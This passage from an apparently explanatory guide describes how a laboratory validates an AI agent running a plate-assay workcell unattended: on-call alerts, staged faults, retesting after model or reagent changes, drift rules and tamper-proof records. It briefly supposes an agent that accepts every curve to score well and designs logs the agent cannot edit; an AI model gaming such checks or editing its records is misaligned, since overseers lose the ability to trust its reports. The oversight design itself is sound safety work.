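The time allowed for a response depends on how long a plate can wait. In the imaginary laboratory, a sealed and parked plate stays usable for an hour. The person on call has 10 minutes to acknowledge an alert before the software calls a second person, and 30 minutes in total to log in and decide what to do. That leaves some margin for a slow connection or a difficult decision.

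The laboratory sends ten unannounced practice alerts over the 30 nights. Even if someone answers all ten on time, the long-run rate of missed alerts could still be one in four, so safety can't depend on someone answering. Any fault that could injure somebody or damage the building has to lead to a safe state without human help.

Once the laboratory removes the person on call, a fault at 9 p.m. will go unattended for ten hours, until 7 a.m. In that time, it must cause no loss beyond the plates already in the workcell. Testers can check this by staging a dropped plate of dye in the evening and leaving it overnight. The workcell passes if, in the morning, the arm has stopped, the liquid is in the tray and the log shows the correct time of the fault.

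Thirty nights without a fault that needed a person would show that such faults affect fewer than about 10% of nights. A laboratory that wants stronger evidence could keep somebody on call for a year. The burden is modest if alerts are rare, and many laboratories might reasonably never take the last step of running the workcell with nobody on call.

Even then, colleagues need to know that the workcell will be running. Caltech asks researchers to tell laboratory members, especially the safety coordinator or laboratory manager, about an unattended reaction.

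### What ends permission

Permission applies to the system that people tested. The imaginary laboratory suspends it after any of these events, until the listed tests are complete:

| Event | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New AI model version or instructions | The agent's decisions on 300 saved plates, staged faults that need a decision, 10 nights on call |
| New driver, or an update to software it operates | Dry runs and staged faults for that device |
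| New batch of a known reagent | Side-by-side comparison with the old batch |
| New kind of reagent | Hazard review, runs with a similar harmless liquid, 50 attended plates |
| Repaired or replaced instrument | Calibration, dry runs, dye plates, 50 attended plates |
| New room layout | Arm positions, camera views, access to the emergency stop, dry runs |
| Near miss | A test that reproduces the cause, then every stage that should have caught it |
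| Unexplained drift | Dye plates on each channel, fresh reference compound, 50 attended plates |

When the model version changes, the laboratory has to retest the agent's decisions on saved plates. It doesn't have to repeat the 240 attended plates, because fixed scripts control the movements and the record of those movements still holds. It would have to repeat them if the agent sent commands live. Three hundred decisions on saved plates without an error would indicate that the agent is wrong on fewer than about 1% of similar plates. The saved set has to include poor curves, because an agent that accepts every curve would score well on good ones.

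The plate reader's driver depends on what appears on the screen, so an update that moves a button counts as a new driver even if nobody has changed the driver's code. The laboratory therefore switches off automatic updates and installs updates during the day.

Reagents matter because a pipetting program is specific to a liquid. Mint reports that Cristian Ponce, Tetsuwan's chief executive, told *Nature* that robots need very specific programming for a liquid's viscosity, how fast they draw it up and the position of the pipette. The 50 attended plates run after a change to a new kind of reagent can rule out only a spoilage rate above about 6%, so the laboratory follows them with more nights on call.

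Drug-discovery laboratories already have methods for validating smaller changes. Eli Lilly and the NIH Chemical Genomics Center's *Assay Validation* (2008) covers bridging studies, which compare an assay before and after an upgrade or minor change. NCATS's *Replicate-Experiment Tutorial* describes a tool that calculates how well two runs agree, which laboratories can also use to validate minor protocol changes. If the imaginary laboratory measured 20 compounds with both batches of a reagent, it could expect to detect an average shift in IC50 of more than about 16%.

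The imaginary laboratory has to define drift before it can suspend permission to run unattended because of it. NanoTemper's *Validating your assay* describes a chart that plots the variation among each plate's control wells against a line at 5%. The laboratory adopts the 5% line and adds two rules for the reference compound. It suspends permission if one plate's IC50 differs from the usual value by more than a factor of two, or if the IC50s of eight plates in a row fall on the same side of that value. A stable workcell would break the second rule by chance about once every 255 plates, or every 25 nights, so staff should expect some false alarms.

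A near miss is an event that avoided harm only by luck, such as an arm stopping just short of an open drawer. If staff can't find its cause, they can't know which stages to repeat, so the laboratory returns to attended runs and starts the 240 plates again.

### Records for a later reader

QuEra requires its coding agents to state which commands ran, what passed, what failed and what went unchecked, as the company explains in *Teaching AI helpers the house rules*. The rule is for software, but stating what went unchecked would be just as useful in a laboratory. In a morning report, the agent might state that it checked the fit of all 70 test curves, but that nobody can confirm how two plates sat in the reader because a camera was offline.

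elmerdata.ai would also have a laboratory keep the approved design, a record of what actually ran, all approvals and any later revisions to the analysis. For this workcell, the full set of records is:

- the approved protocol, the envelope and the agent's permissions on that night
- barcodes for plates and tubes, reagent batches and the contents planned for each well
- versions of the AI model, its instructions, the drivers, the scripts and the instruments' own software
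- calibration dates and results, including the evening dye plate
- every command with its time, the device's reply and any sensor reading that confirms the action
- raw plate readings from before any curve fitting, and camera images of each transfer
- every rejected plate, with its data and the rule that rejected it
- every alert, question, approval and intervention, with the person's name and response time
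- later changes to the analysis, with the reason for each

The instruments should write their own logs where the agent can't edit them. All the computers also need synchronized clocks, because a three-minute difference could make it look as though the arm moved a plate before the liquid handler had finished with it.

Once a month, someone who didn't work on the project picks a random well from a past night's run and tries to determine from the records alone what went into it, which channel delivered it, who or what approved it, and how its reading affected the final IC50. If that person has to ask a colleague, the laboratory adds the missing record before the next unattended night.
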